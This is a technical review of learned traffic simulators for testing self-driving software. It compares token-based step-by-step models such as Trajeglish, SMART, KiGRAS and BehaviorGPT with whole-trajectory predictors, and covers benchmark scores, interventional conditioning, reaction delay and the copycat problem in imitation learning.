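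Trajeglish scored 0.5339 on the original 2023 version of the realism score, ahead of MVTE's 0.5168. Most of the lead came from the interaction features. On the version corrected in December 2023, Trajeglish, retrained on 32 agents at a time, scored 0.6451, only just ahead of MVTE's 0.6448. Trajeglish was still better on the interaction features, but MVTE was better on the map features.

The correction also changed which sampling temperature worked best. A temperature above 1 flattens the model's distribution, making unlikely tokens more common. A temperature of 1.5 gave the best results on the original score, so the best-scoring traffic was more erratic than the model's own estimate of real driving. The best temperature on the corrected score was 1, and 1.5 gave only 0.6078 on the validation scenes.

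### Longer steps and other outputs

MotionLM, which came out a few months before Trajeglish, forecasts the motion of pairs of interacting road users. Each token sets an agent's next movement by adjusting the distance it moved in the last half second up or down, in steps of about 28 centimetres. A car at steady speed therefore repeats the "no change" token. Thirteen possible adjustments along each of two axes give 169 tokens.

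MotionLM encodes the scene once, and its decoder then generates 16 steps for both agents from that fixed encoding and the tokens generated so far. The same decoder can also keep one agent on a chosen path and generate only the other agent's path. When Seff and colleagues prevented each agent's prediction from using the other agent's tokens, the predicted paths overlapped in 4.04% of scenes, compared with 2.92% for the full model. Sharing tokens reduced overlaps by a little over a quarter.

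The fixed encoding is a serious limitation for a simulator. Zhao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) object in *KiGRAS* that MotionLM does not update the surroundings while it decodes. If a van that is not one of the two modelled agents pulls out after three seconds, the decoder still uses the van's position from the start. This is tolerable in a forecaster, which starts again from fresh sensor data a moment later, but a simulator has no fresh data.

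*SMART* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) updates the surroundings at every step and uses longer steps. It applies k-disks to half-second pieces of trajectory to produce motion tokens, with separate lists for vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. The 7-million-parameter model uses 1,024 tokens. All agents move at once, so simulating eight seconds takes 16 steps. The road map is also split into tokens, each covering at most 5 metres.

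The 7-million-parameter model scored 0.7591 on the 2024 version of the realism score. (Liang's figure of 0.7511 is presumably for an earlier version.) A model with 101 million parameters scored 0.7614, so a fourteenfold increase in size improved the score very little. To keep small errors from building up, SMART samples only from the five most probable tokens at each step, which also reduces variety. If those five tokens held 90% of the probability at every step, and the steps were independent, only about 19% of the paths sampled without this limit would use top-five tokens at all 16 steps.

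Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2024) argue in *BehaviorGPT* that a network trained to predict very short steps can achieve a low training loss by copying the previous token, without learning anything about other traffic. This is because a car's movement barely changes from one tenth of a second to the next. BehaviorGPT therefore predicts a patch of ten steps, or one second. Lengthening the patch from one step to ten raised the score from 0.6783 to 0.7335 on validation scenes, though it also lengthened the interval between updates.

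BehaviorGPT also learns to predict each patch after the first from all the patches before it, whereas Wayformer and similar forecasters split each clip only once, into history and future. This yields about eight training examples per agent from a nine-second clip, which may be why BehaviorGPT needs so little data. A 5-million-parameter version scored 0.7396 when trained on a fifth of the dataset and 0.7438 when trained on all of it. The competition entry had 3 million parameters and scored 0.7473.

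KiGRAS predicts a driver's control actions, each of which combines one of 63 accelerations with one of 63 turning rates. A formula for vehicle motion then calculates where the agent ends up half a second later. If a car brakes at 2 metres per second squared, it travels 5.75 metres in that half second from a starting speed of 12 metres per second, and 9.75 metres from a starting speed of 20. With a list of positions, these movements require two tokens, but KiGRAS represents both with the same action.

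The recordings contain positions but not control inputs, so Zhao and colleagues infer the actions from the positions. They find the actions that best reproduce the next few recorded positions, round the first action to the nearest of the 3,969 options, and continue from where the rounded action leads. As in Trajeglish, continuing from the rounded result keeps rounding errors from adding up.

KiGRAS scored 0.7597 on the 2024 version with 0.7 million parameters, narrowly beating a SMART model with ten times as many. This supports the idea that control actions are easier to learn. However, using control actions did not make the motion look more realistic. KiGRAS scored 0.4691 on the speed and acceleration features, slightly below SMART's 0.4759.

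### Tokens or continuous outputs

BehaviorGPT is the only one of these models without a fixed list of motions. For each agent and patch, it predicts 16 candidate paths with probabilities, much as Wayformer does for eight seconds, and the simulator draws one. Eight successive draws allow about 4.3 billion different paths for each agent.

The main argument for tokens is that they impose no shape on the distribution. Philion and colleagues doubt that a mixture of a few bell curves can fit real driving. A token model can reproduce every path in the dataset to within about a centimetre. Seff and colleagues suspect that coarse tokens also help by keeping small inaccuracies from reaching the model, but they did not test this.

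BehaviorGPT, which produces continuous outputs, scored lower than the token-based SMART on speed and acceleration (0.4333 against 0.4759), even though rounding should put tokens at a disadvantage on these features. This accounts for most of the gap between the two models. Their interaction scores were almost equal, at 0.7997 for BehaviorGPT and 0.8039 for SMART. Zhou and colleagues think a formula for vehicle motion would fix BehaviorGPT's weakness, which suggests that continuous outputs have little to do with it.

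To try to settle the question, Wu, Gao and colleagues rebuilt MVTE, which outputs continuous trajectories, at about the same size as a version of SMART, which outputs tokens, and added recordings from other datasets to the training of both. On Waymo's scenes, SMART improved and the rebuilt MVTE got worse. They attribute the difference to tokens and the cross-entropy loss. But MVTE is also based on MTR and predicts much longer trajectories, so the two models differ in architecture as well as output.

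The way the tokens are made also affects the results. The same team compared k-disks with a token list learned by a neural network. The learned list did slightly better when the simulator was trained and run on Waymo data. When the simulator was trained on the nuPlan dataset and run on Waymo's scenes, k-disks scored much higher on interaction, 0.785 against 0.687. The learned list was probably overfitted to one dataset.

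### The cost of going in order

| Model | Choice at each step | Step length | Steps in 8 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajeglish | 384 movements | 0.1 s | 80 for each agent in turn |
| MotionLM | 169 changes of movement | 0.5 s | 16 |
| SMART | 1,024 path pieces | 0.5 s | 16 |
| KiGRAS | 3,969 control actions | 0.5 s | 16 |
| BehaviorGPT | 16 predicted paths | 1 s | 8 |

BehaviorGPT's competition entry carried out only half of each patch, so it too took 16 steps.

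The steps of a rollout have to run in order, even with extra hardware, but separate rollouts can run in parallel. MotionLM took 19.9 milliseconds to generate 16 futures for two agents and 137.7 milliseconds to generate 256, or about seven times as long for sixteen times as many.

Much of the computation also carries over from one step to the next. SMART describes positions relative to each other rather than to one fixed origin, so the vectors it has computed for past steps stay valid as the cars move. It stores these vectors and computes new ones only for the latest step. Wu, Gao and colleagues report an average time per step of under 10 milliseconds in one part of their paper and 17 milliseconds in another, both much shorter than the half second of traffic that each step covers.

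Predicting whole trajectories in a single pass takes less compute if nothing in the scene has to react. But when predictions must update every half second, Wayformer also needs 16 calls, and the simulator discards nearly all the motion each call predicts. A step-by-step model can therefore take less compute for the same responsiveness.

Step-by-step generation is at a disadvantage in forecasting, where the planner needs a short list of futures with probabilities. Wayformer outputs the probabilities directly, while MotionLM has to generate many rollouts, group similar ones and count how many fall in each group. A single MotionLM model had no sufficiently close prediction in 55.6% of scenes with 16 rollouts, and in 49.4% with 512. Simulators don't have this problem because they use individual rollouts.

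### The design in 2026

Half-second tokens are still in use. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) describes a simulator that uses 2,048 of them. The larger change is that newer systems also generate the arrival of new road users, which WOSAC does not cover.

*Long-term Traffic Simulation via Structured Autoregressive Modeling* (Xiao, Feng and Yan, 2026) describes RosettaSim, a model from the University of Hong Kong that splits each step in two. The model first draws motion tokens for all the agents already in the scene at the same time. It then adds new agents one by one, using three tokens to set each one's type, the grid square where it appears and the direction it faces. Each of these tokens depends on the ones before it, and a stop token ends the list. Moving the existing agents together keeps the step fast, and adding new ones in sequence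 lets the model avoid placing a second car in the square the first has just taken.

The network that does this is a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, attached to SMART's scene encoder. Xiao and colleagues chose it because motion tokens follow Zipf's law, as words do. A few tokens, such as those for cruising and standing still, account for most of the data, while the many others are rare. In one experiment the score rose from SMART's 0.7631 to 0.7658, and they estimate that 37% of the gain, about 0.001, came from the language model's earlier training on text. Larger language models did no better.

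On the 2025 version of the score, RosettaSim reached 0.7833 without newcomers, and SMART 0.7814. In 31-second rollouts with newcomers, RosettaSim matched the recorded numbers of vehicles entering and leaving more closely than SMART did, but scored lower on the behaviour of individual agents (0.7414 against 0.7602). Xiao and colleagues attribute SMART's higher score to its emptier roads, where agents have fewer chances to collide. This is plausible, but they did not rerun the comparison at equal density.

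*Apollo World*, from November 2026, uses a step-by-step token model to move the traffic and a separate generative model, related to diffusion, to fill newly reached stretches of road with vehicles in a few passes. A fallback module takes over whenever the token model returns an invalid move.

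## How simulated drivers react to a car the model does not control

In a safety test, the traffic model controls everyone except the ego vehicle. Montali, Philion and their colleagues both reason from this fact to a limit on which models are suitable. Taken as far as it will go, the argument is:

1. The software under test chooses the ego vehicle's move at every step, and the traffic model can't know that move beforehand.
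2. Other agents may respond only to what has already happened.
3. A future fixed in advance can't respond to anything that happens later.
4. Therefore whole-trajectory prediction is unfit for testing how the ego vehicle interacts with traffic.

These tests are designed to let the driving software depart from the recorded drive. If the ego vehicle simply repeated that drive, the test would not need reactive traffic. The interesting moments in a test are when the software changes its plan, although its next move is often easy to guess because it usually plans a few seconds ahead.

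### WOSAC's factorisation rule

WOSAC has a rule that enforces the first two claims. Write "past" for the map, the traffic signals and the states of all agents before step t. The rule is then

p(egoₜ, othersₜ | past) = π(egoₜ | past) × q(othersₜ | past)

where π is the ego vehicle's policy and q is the traffic model. The two affect each other only through the past, so a tester can replace π with a new release of the driving software and leave q alone. Trajeglish departs from the formula slightly, because its other agents' moves also depend on the ego vehicle's move in the same tenth of a second.

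Montali and colleagues illustrate the rule with one valid and one invalid algorithm:

| Valid | Invalid |
|---|---|
| For each step t from 1 to 80: | (no loop over time) |
| draw the ego vehicle's next state, given everything before step t | Draw the ego vehicle's whole future, given the recorded history |
| for each other agent, draw its next state, given everything before step t | For each other agent, draw its whole future, given the recorded history |
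| combine the new states into one scene, which joins the past | (nothing joins the past) |
| Return the 80 scenes | Return the whole futures |

Both algorithms keep the ego vehicle's policy separate from that of the other vehicles. The invalid one fails because every draw uses only the recorded history, so the ego vehicle's move at step 30 can't affect the other vehicles at step 31.

Several 2023 entries broke the rule. Collision Avoidance Detour used separate versions of MTR for the ego vehicle and the other agents, as the formula requires, but predicted all eight seconds at once. Montali and colleagues warn that the method's resampling of colliding paths could delete collisions that the ego vehicle caused, which would make the software under test look safer than it is. MTR+++ updated too rarely and did not separate the ego vehicle from the traffic. Joint-MultiPath++ broke both parts of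 the rule by predicting all agents in a single pass. MVTA, the model behind the winning entry MVTE, followed both parts.

The rule would be hard to enforce even if entrants submitted programs instead of trajectories, because a program with a memory could compute all eight seconds on the first call and then return them one step at a time. Montali and colleagues suggest running each entry against a driving policy that the entrant doesn't control. Without such a test, the realism score only covers reactions among agents that one entrant controls. *Beyond Simulation* (Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues, 2025) examines the score by comparing scenes in which the model controls every agent with scenes in which it controls only some.

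### Braking at three seconds

Suppose the ego vehicle has merged and is 20 metres ahead of the hatchback, with both travelling at 15 metres per second. At 3 seconds, the ego vehicle's software brakes at 4 metres per second squared for no reason visible to other drivers. An attentive driver in the hatchback would start braking at about 3.8 seconds. If the hatchback then brakes equally hard, each second of delay reduces the gap between the stopped cars by 15 metres.

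| How the simulator moves the hatchback | Starts braking | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whole future fixed at the start | Never | Hits the ego vehicle at 6.2 s |
| Whole future predicted from the ego vehicle's full future | 2.5 s, for example | Stops 27.5 m behind |
| Step by step | 3.8 s | Stops 8 m behind |

The fixed future fails in the same way as log replay. The early braking in the second row has a less obvious cause. In recordings, a leading car usually brakes for something the driver behind can also see, such as a queue or a red light, so both cars slow at about the same time. A model that receives the leader's full future can learn to slow the follower before the leader brakes. The gap in the simulation then grows, and dangerous braking by the leader looks harmless. The step-by-step model can't make this mistake, because its input contains no braking until after 3 seconds.

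### Observing a future and intervening on it

The early braking comes from treating the ego vehicle's future as an observation. Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022), in *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, argue that a model should treat it as an intervention. We can infer something about what the surrounding traffic was doing beforehand from seeing a driver brake, but not from making a car brake ourselves.

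The difference is easy to write down. Let R be the ego vehicle's whole path, with moves rₜ, and let H be the hatchback's path, with moves hₜ. If both vehicles move at once in each step, then

observing: p(H | R) ∝ Πₜ p(hₜ | past) × p(rₜ | past)

intervening: p(H | do(R)) = Πₜ p(hₜ | past)

The extra factor, p(rₜ | past), is the probability that a recorded driver in the ego vehicle's place would have made that move. It gives more weight to futures in which the move was sensible.

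Seff and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car stopped behind another car and planning to move forward. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the front car moves off within two seconds half the time. A human driver behind it follows 90% of the time if it has moved, and creeps forward 1% of the time if it hasn't. If we observe the rear car moving forward, the probability that the front car has moved is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.005), or about 99%. If software makes the rear car move forward regardless of what the front car does, the probability is still 50%. A planner using the 99% figure would estimate a 1% chance of a crash when the real chance is 50%.

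Tang and colleagues simulated a less extreme case. Two cars approach a crossing point from 15 metres away, a human-driven car at 8 metres per second and a robot car at 5. Both normally follow a noisy version of IDM, under which the slower robot would probably give way. Instead, the robot plans to accelerate hard to 10 metres per second. Predictions that treat the robot's path as an observation show the human always yielding and the cars never colliding. But when the robot carries out the plan, the human sometimes doesn't yield, and often brakes much later than predicted.

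Accuracy on recorded data can't reveal this problem. Nobody intervened in the recordings, so a model that treats the ego vehicle's future as evidence will predict the recordings better. Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction*, gave a one-pass predictor the full future of another car. This cut its probability-weighted error by 10%, from 3.49 to 3.14 metres, across more than 8 million pairs of vehicles. Their model estimates something closer to what agent B was doing when a human driver took action X, although they present it as a way of asking "If I take action X, what will agent B do?"

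Tolstaya and colleagues preferred predicting the whole trajectory in one pass because errors can compound in step-by-step sampling, the variety of samples is hard to control, and random sampling is risky in a safety-critical system. The last objection matters much less in a simulator, which needs random samples.

MotionLM allows a more direct comparison. Seff and colleagues took scenes with two interacting road users and predicted one of them, giving the model different amounts of information about the other's recorded path:

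| Information about the other road user's future | minADE | Miss rate | Soft mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.607 m | 14.1% | 0.395 |
| Its path up to the current step | 0.600 m | 13.8% | 0.410 |
| Its whole path from the start | 0.590 m | 13.4% | 0.427 |

The miss rate is the share of cases with no sufficiently close prediction. Soft mAP is a forecasting score that also takes the predicted probabilities into account, and higher is better. More than half of the improvement in soft mAP, 0.018 out of 0.032, came from information that no driver could have had at the time. Seff and colleagues say the better scores in the bottom row are largely due to predictions that would make no sense as reactions. They give examples but don't count how often this happens.

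Tang and colleagues measured the leak in another forecaster, Trajectron++, which predicts six seconds ahead. They split the ego vehicle's future path into three two-second pieces and estimated how much each piece improved the prediction of other agents' first two seconds. The later two pieces come after those two seconds and should contribute nothing, but they accounted for about 39% of the improvement in average position error. When they removed the input that carried the whole path, the contribution of the later pieces fell to zero and the model's minADE stayed at 1.61 metres. On a likelihood measure, however, the model's advantage over a version with no information about the ego vehicle's future fell from 13% to 5%, so the version with the leak would have ranked higher on a benchmark that used likelihood.

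A step-by-step model can compute the interventional version, which is the one a planner should use, with almost no extra work. In *INTERACT*, Distelzweig, Look and colleagues (2026) use SMART inside a motion planner to estimate how traffic would react to several candidate plans. At each step, they overwrite the ego vehicle's sampled token with the plan's token, which needs no retraining. They call this "exact conditioning", but in the terms above it is an intervention, because the factor p(rₜ | past) drops out.

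In a simulator, the ego vehicle's future usually doesn't exist yet, so it can't leak to the traffic model. Leakage arises when a tester scripts the ego vehicle's path in advance and gives the model all of it, or when one model generates the ego vehicle and the traffic together, as in SceneDiffuser, where the two coordinate unrealistically.

### Anticipation and missing causes

Human drivers anticipate what others will do, which is one objection to the claim that agents respond only to the past. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) describes a planner that gives its traffic predictor the ego vehicle's full path, on the grounds that other road users act partly on uncertain guesses about what the ego vehicle will do.

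Drivers anticipate what other vehicles will do. If the ego vehicle is closing in on a slow lorry, another driver may ease off before the ego vehicle brakes. But that driver is guessing from what has happened so far, and the guess can be wrong. A step-by-step model can learn to make the same prediction from the same history. *Prediction by Anticipation* also treats drivers as responding to the anticipated motion of others, and it still breaks the process into sequential samples. Giving the model the ego vehicle's true future makes every simulated driver's guess better informed than it should be, which is particularly unhelpful in a test meant to find misunderstandings.

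A bigger problem is that the model's history leaves out some of what a human driver would see, usually including turn signals. Without them, a simulated driver can't make room when the ego vehicle starts indicating, as a real driver might, and can respond only once the ego vehicle starts to move across. Better data can fix this, and the private dataset that Tolstaya and colleagues used records turn signals.

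A model can also learn false reactions when information is missing from its data. Suppose that in many recordings two cars side by side brake for a pedestrian who is missing from the data, and the left-hand car brakes slightly earlier. The model may learn that a car should brake whenever the car to its left does. If new software then brakes the left-hand car for no reason, the simulated car beside it brakes too. This reaction is wrong even though it comes after its supposed cause. Seff and colleagues say that respecting the order of time removes certain spurious correlations but doesn't let a model learn causes from recordings alone.

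### One simulated car among replayed ones

Philion and colleagues tested Trajeglish by having it control one agent in each scene while all the others followed their recorded paths. They measured the average distance between that agent's simulated and recorded paths, and compared it with the distance when Trajeglish controlled every agent. The scenes had up to 24 agents and lasted 6.4 seconds.

The experiments also included restricted versions of the model. One could not use moves made in the same step, and another could use only the chosen agent's own past moves. When the model controlled every agent, all the versions that had a map performed about equally well. When the other agents replayed their recorded moves, the full model and the version without same-step information both got closer to the recording. The full model did best when the chosen agent moved last in each step, after the replayed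 agents.

This isn't clear evidence of good reactions because, as Philion and colleagues point out, the replayed cars' motion reveals what the simulated car did in the recording. Suppose the hatchback braked in the recording and a van behind it braked in response. On replay, the van brakes at the same moment even if the simulated hatchback hasn't slowed down. The model has learned that vans brake behind braking cars, so it may slow the hatchback because the van slowed. This reverses cause and effect, but it brings the simulated path closer to the recorded one.

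The experiment shows that Trajeglish uses the motion of agents outside its control, but not whether it reacts well to something new, because every replayed car did exactly what it had done in the recording. A better test would change a replayed car's behaviour and check whether the simulated drivers responded plausibly, although there would be no recorded responses to compare theirs with.

Philion and colleagues also found that making the model more robust can make it less reactive. The noise they add to the input tokens in training blurs the positions of other agents, which can make the model less responsive to them. The noise helped mainly when the model controlled every agent. WOSAC is run that way, so tuning a model for its WOSAC score could make it worse at reacting to a car controlled by outside software.

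### Reaction delay

The argument against whole-trajectory prediction has a gap between its last two steps. A fixed future can't respond, but a predicted trajectory is fixed only until the next update. The model therefore receives any new event after at most one update interval. At 15 metres per second, a car travels this far in the meantime:

| Simulator | Update interval | Distance at 15 m/s |
|---|---|---|
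| MVTA, Trajeglish | 0.1 s | 1.5 m |
| Wayformer as run by Montali and colleagues, SMART | 0.5 s | 7.5 m |
| Slowest allowed by Waymo's 2024 rules | 1 s | 15 m |
| MTR+++ | 2 s | 30 m |
| Joint-MultiPath++ | 8 s | 120 m |

Whether a model predicts step by step or whole trajectories doesn't determine its reaction delay, since Wayformer and SMART both update every half second here. MVTA predicts a full second of motion but carries out only the first tenth of a second before updating, so it updates five times as often as SMART. Whole-trajectory models can therefore react quickly enough for interactive testing if they update often enough. However, frequent updates can reduce accuracy, especially in models trained in open loop.

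MotionLM gives some evidence that the delay itself matters. Seff and colleagues varied how often the two modelled road users exchanged information, from once at the start of the eight-second prediction to twice a second, and kept the rest of the architecture the same. More frequent exchanges generally made the joint predictions more accurate and reduced the number of overlapping paths.

How short the update interval must be depends partly on human reaction time. In the braking example, a driver takes 0.8 seconds to respond. A model that updates every half second will have received some data on the other car's braking by then, so it can still start the hatchback's braking on time. In this case, the half-second interval need not add 7.5 metres, or any distance, to the stopping distance.

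An interval of two seconds is much worse, and whether the cars crash depends on when the ego vehicle brakes between model calls. Suppose the simulator calls the model at 0, 2, 4 and 6 seconds. If the ego vehicle brakes at 3 seconds, the hatchback can start braking at 4 seconds and stop 5 metres behind it. If the ego vehicle brakes just after 2 seconds, the hatchback still can't respond until 4 seconds, nearly 2 seconds late. Braking equally hard, it would need a gap of almost 30 metres to avoid a crash, but it has only 20.

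Small changes in the ego vehicle's path may matter less. *INTERACT* assumes that other drivers react mainly to the intention behind a path, such as merging early or waiting, and much less to its exact shape. The planner therefore computes one prediction for each intention and reuses it while adjusting the path, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. If the assumption is right, a simulator can also keep its prediction for the hatchback while the ego vehicle makes small corrections, and a long update interval causes most of its errors when the ego vehicle brakes suddenly or abandons a merge. Distelzweig and colleagues report state-of-the-art planning results with this method, but those results don't directly test how human drivers react.

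## How past movements shape later decisions

A simulated driver can respond only to the history that the model receives. Wayformer and MTR read about one second of recorded motion and predict the next eight seconds in one pass, so they have to predict any interaction within those eight seconds from that one second. If the ego vehicle is already drifting towards a hatchback's lane during the recorded second, the model can predict that the hatchback will brake at second three, but the input contains no sign of a drift that starts at second two.

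A step-by-step model receives a history that grows as the simulation runs. After three seconds, the history contains all the simulated motion so far, including the ego vehicle's. It also contains the model's own mistakes, which is one reason errors can grow.

Updating a fixed-horizon predictor often gives it more recent information, but its window of past movement stays the same length. At an all-way stop, the driver who arrived first goes first. If one car stopped four seconds ago and another two seconds ago, a one-second window shows two stationary cars but not which arrived first. A step-by-step model that simulated both arrivals still has them in its history.

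That history is also limited, since Philion and colleagues trained Trajeglish on 32 steps (3.2 seconds) at a time. But longer training histories may not matter much for the benchmark. Zhou and colleagues trained one version of BehaviorGPT on five-second pieces and ran it for the full 9.1 seconds. It scored 0.7333, against 0.7349 for a version trained on full-length clips. The score averages over many ordinary scenes, and probably few of them depend on who arrived first.

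### What an agent gains from moves in the same step

Trajeglish moves its agents one after another within each tenth of a second, so Philion and colleagues could measure how much the prediction for one agent improves when the model already has the other agents' moves. They measured this with negative log-likelihood, which is also the model's training loss, and varied how many agents moved first and how many steps of history the model had.

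Including the other agents' moves always improved the prediction, but the improvement shrank as the history grew and was much smaller once the model had more than four steps (0.4 seconds) of history. WOSAC gives its entrants 11 frames, which is well past that point.

This is probably because Trajeglish's starting input gives each agent's position and heading but not its speed. Before an agent has any history, a neighbouring car that moves 1.2 metres shows that traffic is flowing. A few steps later, the agent's own movements show the same thing.

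Philion and colleagues give two more reasons for this dependence in recordings, besides the missing eye contact and turn signals. A recording samples the scene at intervals, so when drivers interact between two frames, they appear to coordinate simultaneously. It also lasts only 10 to 20 seconds, so something that happened before it began may still be affecting several drivers. For example, two cars might pull out together because a fire engine passed just before the recording started.

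Researchers disagree about how much same-step dependence between agents matters. Rahmani and colleagues call the ordering of agents within a step critical. *Learning Rollout from Sampling* (2026) describes a token simulator that draws every agent's move independently, given the shared history. The likelihood analysis supports leaving the dependence out on average, but an average can hide the few moments when two cars go for the same gap. Trajeglish's vehicles collided more often without same-step information, even when they started with a longer history.

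In the fire engine example, one car's move helps to predict the other's because it is evidence of a shared cause that is missing from the data. Neither move causes the other, so if a tester forced the first car to stay parked, the second driver would still pull out.

### A causal mask and a causal effect

A causal mask hides later steps from the network, which guarantees that a model's inputs come before its outputs in time. The recorded drivers may still have been responding to something other than those inputs, so the mask doesn't establish a causal effect, which is what would change in a driver's behaviour if an earlier event had been different.

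*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. Two networks learn to drive from the same recordings, but one also receives an image of the dashboard, where a light comes on when the driver brakes. Both reach a low training error. On the road, the network without the dashboard image drives well, while the other brakes only when the light is already on.

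Suppose each stop lasts 20 steps, and the brake light comes on one step after the driver presses the pedal and goes off one step after the driver releases it. The rule "brake when the light is on" is wrong at only two steps per stop, and the probability that the driver is braking given that the light is on, p(brake | light on), is 19/20, or 95%. But if someone switched the light on by hand on an empty road, the driver would not brake any more than usual. This means p(brake | do(light on)), where "do" marks an intervention, is no higher than p(brake).

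The light and the braking have a common cause, which *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) identifies as the hazard that first made the driver brake. A causal mask doesn't correct for this, because the light came on before the next moment of braking.

To test for a causal effect, researchers change an input and check whether the output changes as it should. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes such tests on driving models. In its examples of failures by a model trained by imitation, speeding up the cars ahead or behind should have made the model's own car go faster, but the car's predicted position stayed the same. These examples were chosen to show failures, so they don't show how common the problem is.

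### The copycat problem

A model's own past movements can mislead it in the same way as a dashboard light. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) calls this the copycat problem and gives the example of a car that waits at a red light and drives off when it turns green. A model that always repeats the driver's previous action is right at every step except the one where the car starts, which is 79 steps out of 80 in an eight-second clip. But when the model drives the car itself, the previous action is always to stay stopped, so the car never starts.

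Wen and colleagues propose that the problem arises when a driver's successive actions are strongly correlated and the model can recover past actions from its input. Step-by-step traffic simulators meet both conditions, because a car's motion hardly changes in a tenth of a second and a token model's input is a list of past moves.

A simulator that samples its moves would fail differently from Wen and colleagues' car. If a waiting car starts once in every 80 steps, a model that ignores the traffic light would start it with a probability of 1.25% at each step. The simulated car would move off within a second of the light turning green only 12% of the time, and it would be just as likely to move off in any given second of red. The realism score's speed feature would barely penalize the bad timing, and the score had no traffic-light feature until 2025.

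Most of the evidence that imitators copy past actions comes from outside traffic simulation. Wen and colleagues trained models to control six simulated robots using the last two observations. They then trained a small network to predict the next action from the previous nine. In all six tasks, the imitator's actions were easier to predict than the expert's. For a simulated humanoid, the prediction error was 0.018 for the imitator and 0.693 for the expert. Imitators with more predictable actions also tended to do worse at their tasks, and some that controlled a two-legged robot called HalfCheetah never started to move.

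De Haan and colleagues point to earlier results from driving in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, where one network received the car's past positions and an otherwise identical one did not:

| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Error measure on held-out recordings (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

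The collision counts varied widely between runs, but the other measures also indicate that the network with more information drove worse, even though it predicted recorded driving better.

A lower prediction error is therefore weak evidence that extra history helps a simulator. Zhao and colleagues added each agent's previous control action to the input of KiGRAS and report that the cross-entropy on held-out scenes fell from 1.839 to 1.786. Either better use of context or copying the previous action would lower it, and they did not compare simulations with and without the change. KiGRAS's strong benchmark score suggests that any copying did limited damage, perhaps because its half-second steps make successive actions less alike. Zhou and colleagues lengthened BehaviorGPT's steps for the same reason.

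### Removing the shortcut

The simplest remedy is to hide the car's past movements from the network in some training examples. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a Waymo driving network on 30 million examples, or about 60 days of driving. They warn that such a network may learn to stop at a stop sign only when the car's recent motion shows it already slowing down. They therefore deleted the car's past positions from half of the training examples and kept only the current one, so the network had to find the reason for stopping elsewhere in the scene.

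Deleting the past also deletes useful information, such as the car's speed. Wen and colleagues tried to be more selective. They trained a second network to work out the previous action from the correct next action and the first network's internal summary of the scene, and they trained the first network to make this as hard as possible. Hiding information that the next action already revealed would not have made the task harder, so the first network removed only the part of the previous action that was useless for predicting the next one.

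De Haan and colleagues trained one network to drive with any subset of its inputs. Recordings alone can't in general show which inputs are causes, so the team found the right subset by letting the network act or by asking an expert what to do in selected situations.

Whole-trajectory predictors are also prone to the problem, since they can extrapolate the last second of motion over the next eight. Zhou, Shi and Li (2025), in *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, used MTR to drive the ego vehicle in 3,888 Waymo scenes. They then gave the car other plausible goals, such as a left turn where the recorded driver went straight, while keeping the same second of history. MTR reached the original goal in 51% of scenes. With the new goals, it succeeded in only 31% and got stuck in 45%, even though the researchers picked the candidate trajectory nearest the goal at each step. Copying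 isn't the only possible explanation, because MTR never received the goal as an input and the new goals often required rarer manoeuvres.

Adding reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outcomes, raised completion on the new set to 50% and nearly eliminated stuck cars. However, collisions rose from 16% to 22% and road departures from 9% to 27%.

Researchers still face the copycat problem in late 2026. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) describes a camera-based driving model and warns that such models tend to hold their current speed and brake too late when the car ahead slows down. To counter this, KE:SAI trains the network to interpret camera images before adding the car's speed as an input. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) cites earlier tests in which planners barely reacted to badly corrupted camera images but reacted strongly to a changed speed reading.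 Common tests encourage this behavior because they measure the distance from a recorded path, which, according to *LaWanle* (2026), rewards models for extrapolating the car's own motion.

*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) concludes that each form of the problem has needed its own fix, and that nobody has shown that any of these fixes works on another form. In the robot system it studies, copying an input exactly solves part of the training task, so more data would not help. It also notes that researchers disagree about the cause, with some blaming the feedback of a model's own errors instead of causal confusion. The two explanations overlap, because a false cue is harmless while the model stays close to the recorded driving and becomes harmful when the model's own actions break the link between the cue and the real cause.

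*MOON* (2026) studies robots that follow written instructions and keep going the wrong way after a mistake. Most of the harm from their history remained when it was replaced with copies of the current image or with noise, so the content of the history was not the main problem. The paper's remedy is to clear the history when an alarm detects that the robot has gone off course.

All of this work concerns robots or the ego vehicle. Direct evidence for simulated traffic is more limited. It is mostly BehaviorGPT's improvement with longer steps, but lengthening the steps also changed how often the model updated.

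### Keeping an intention

Human drivers also act on things that their recent motion doesn't show, such as where they are going and how much risk they will accept. With a whole-trajectory predictor, a simulated driver follows one candidate trajectory until the next update, while a step-by-step model has to select the same course again at every step. The past motion it receives as input helps it do this once a lane change has begun, but some intentions take longer to show in a driver's motion.

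Suppose that half of the drivers waiting to turn across traffic are patient, with a 1% chance of pulling out in each tenth of a second, and half are bold, with a 10% chance. After eight seconds, 22% of all the drivers are still waiting, and nearly all of these are patient. Now suppose a simulator picks each driver's type again at every step. Every driver then has a 5.5% chance of pulling out at each step, and only 1% are still waiting after eight seconds. The simulator has the right mixture of types at every step, but almost none of its drivers stay patient for the whole eight seconds.

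A step-by-step model with a long enough history can avoid this without representing types. A driver who has waited for three seconds is 95% likely to be patient, so the model should lower the chance of pulling out to about 1.5% per step. The chain rule allows the model to learn this, but only if the history covers the wait and training picks up such a weak signal.

*TrafficBots* (Zhang, Liniger and colleagues, 2023) makes the intention explicit. Its simulator moves each agent a tenth of a second at a time, but first draws a destination and a personality for it, which stay fixed for the whole rollout. The destination is a piece of road on the map, and the personality is a list of 16 numbers that represents driving style. Given these, the model's moves are deterministic, so all the variety comes from the initial draws.

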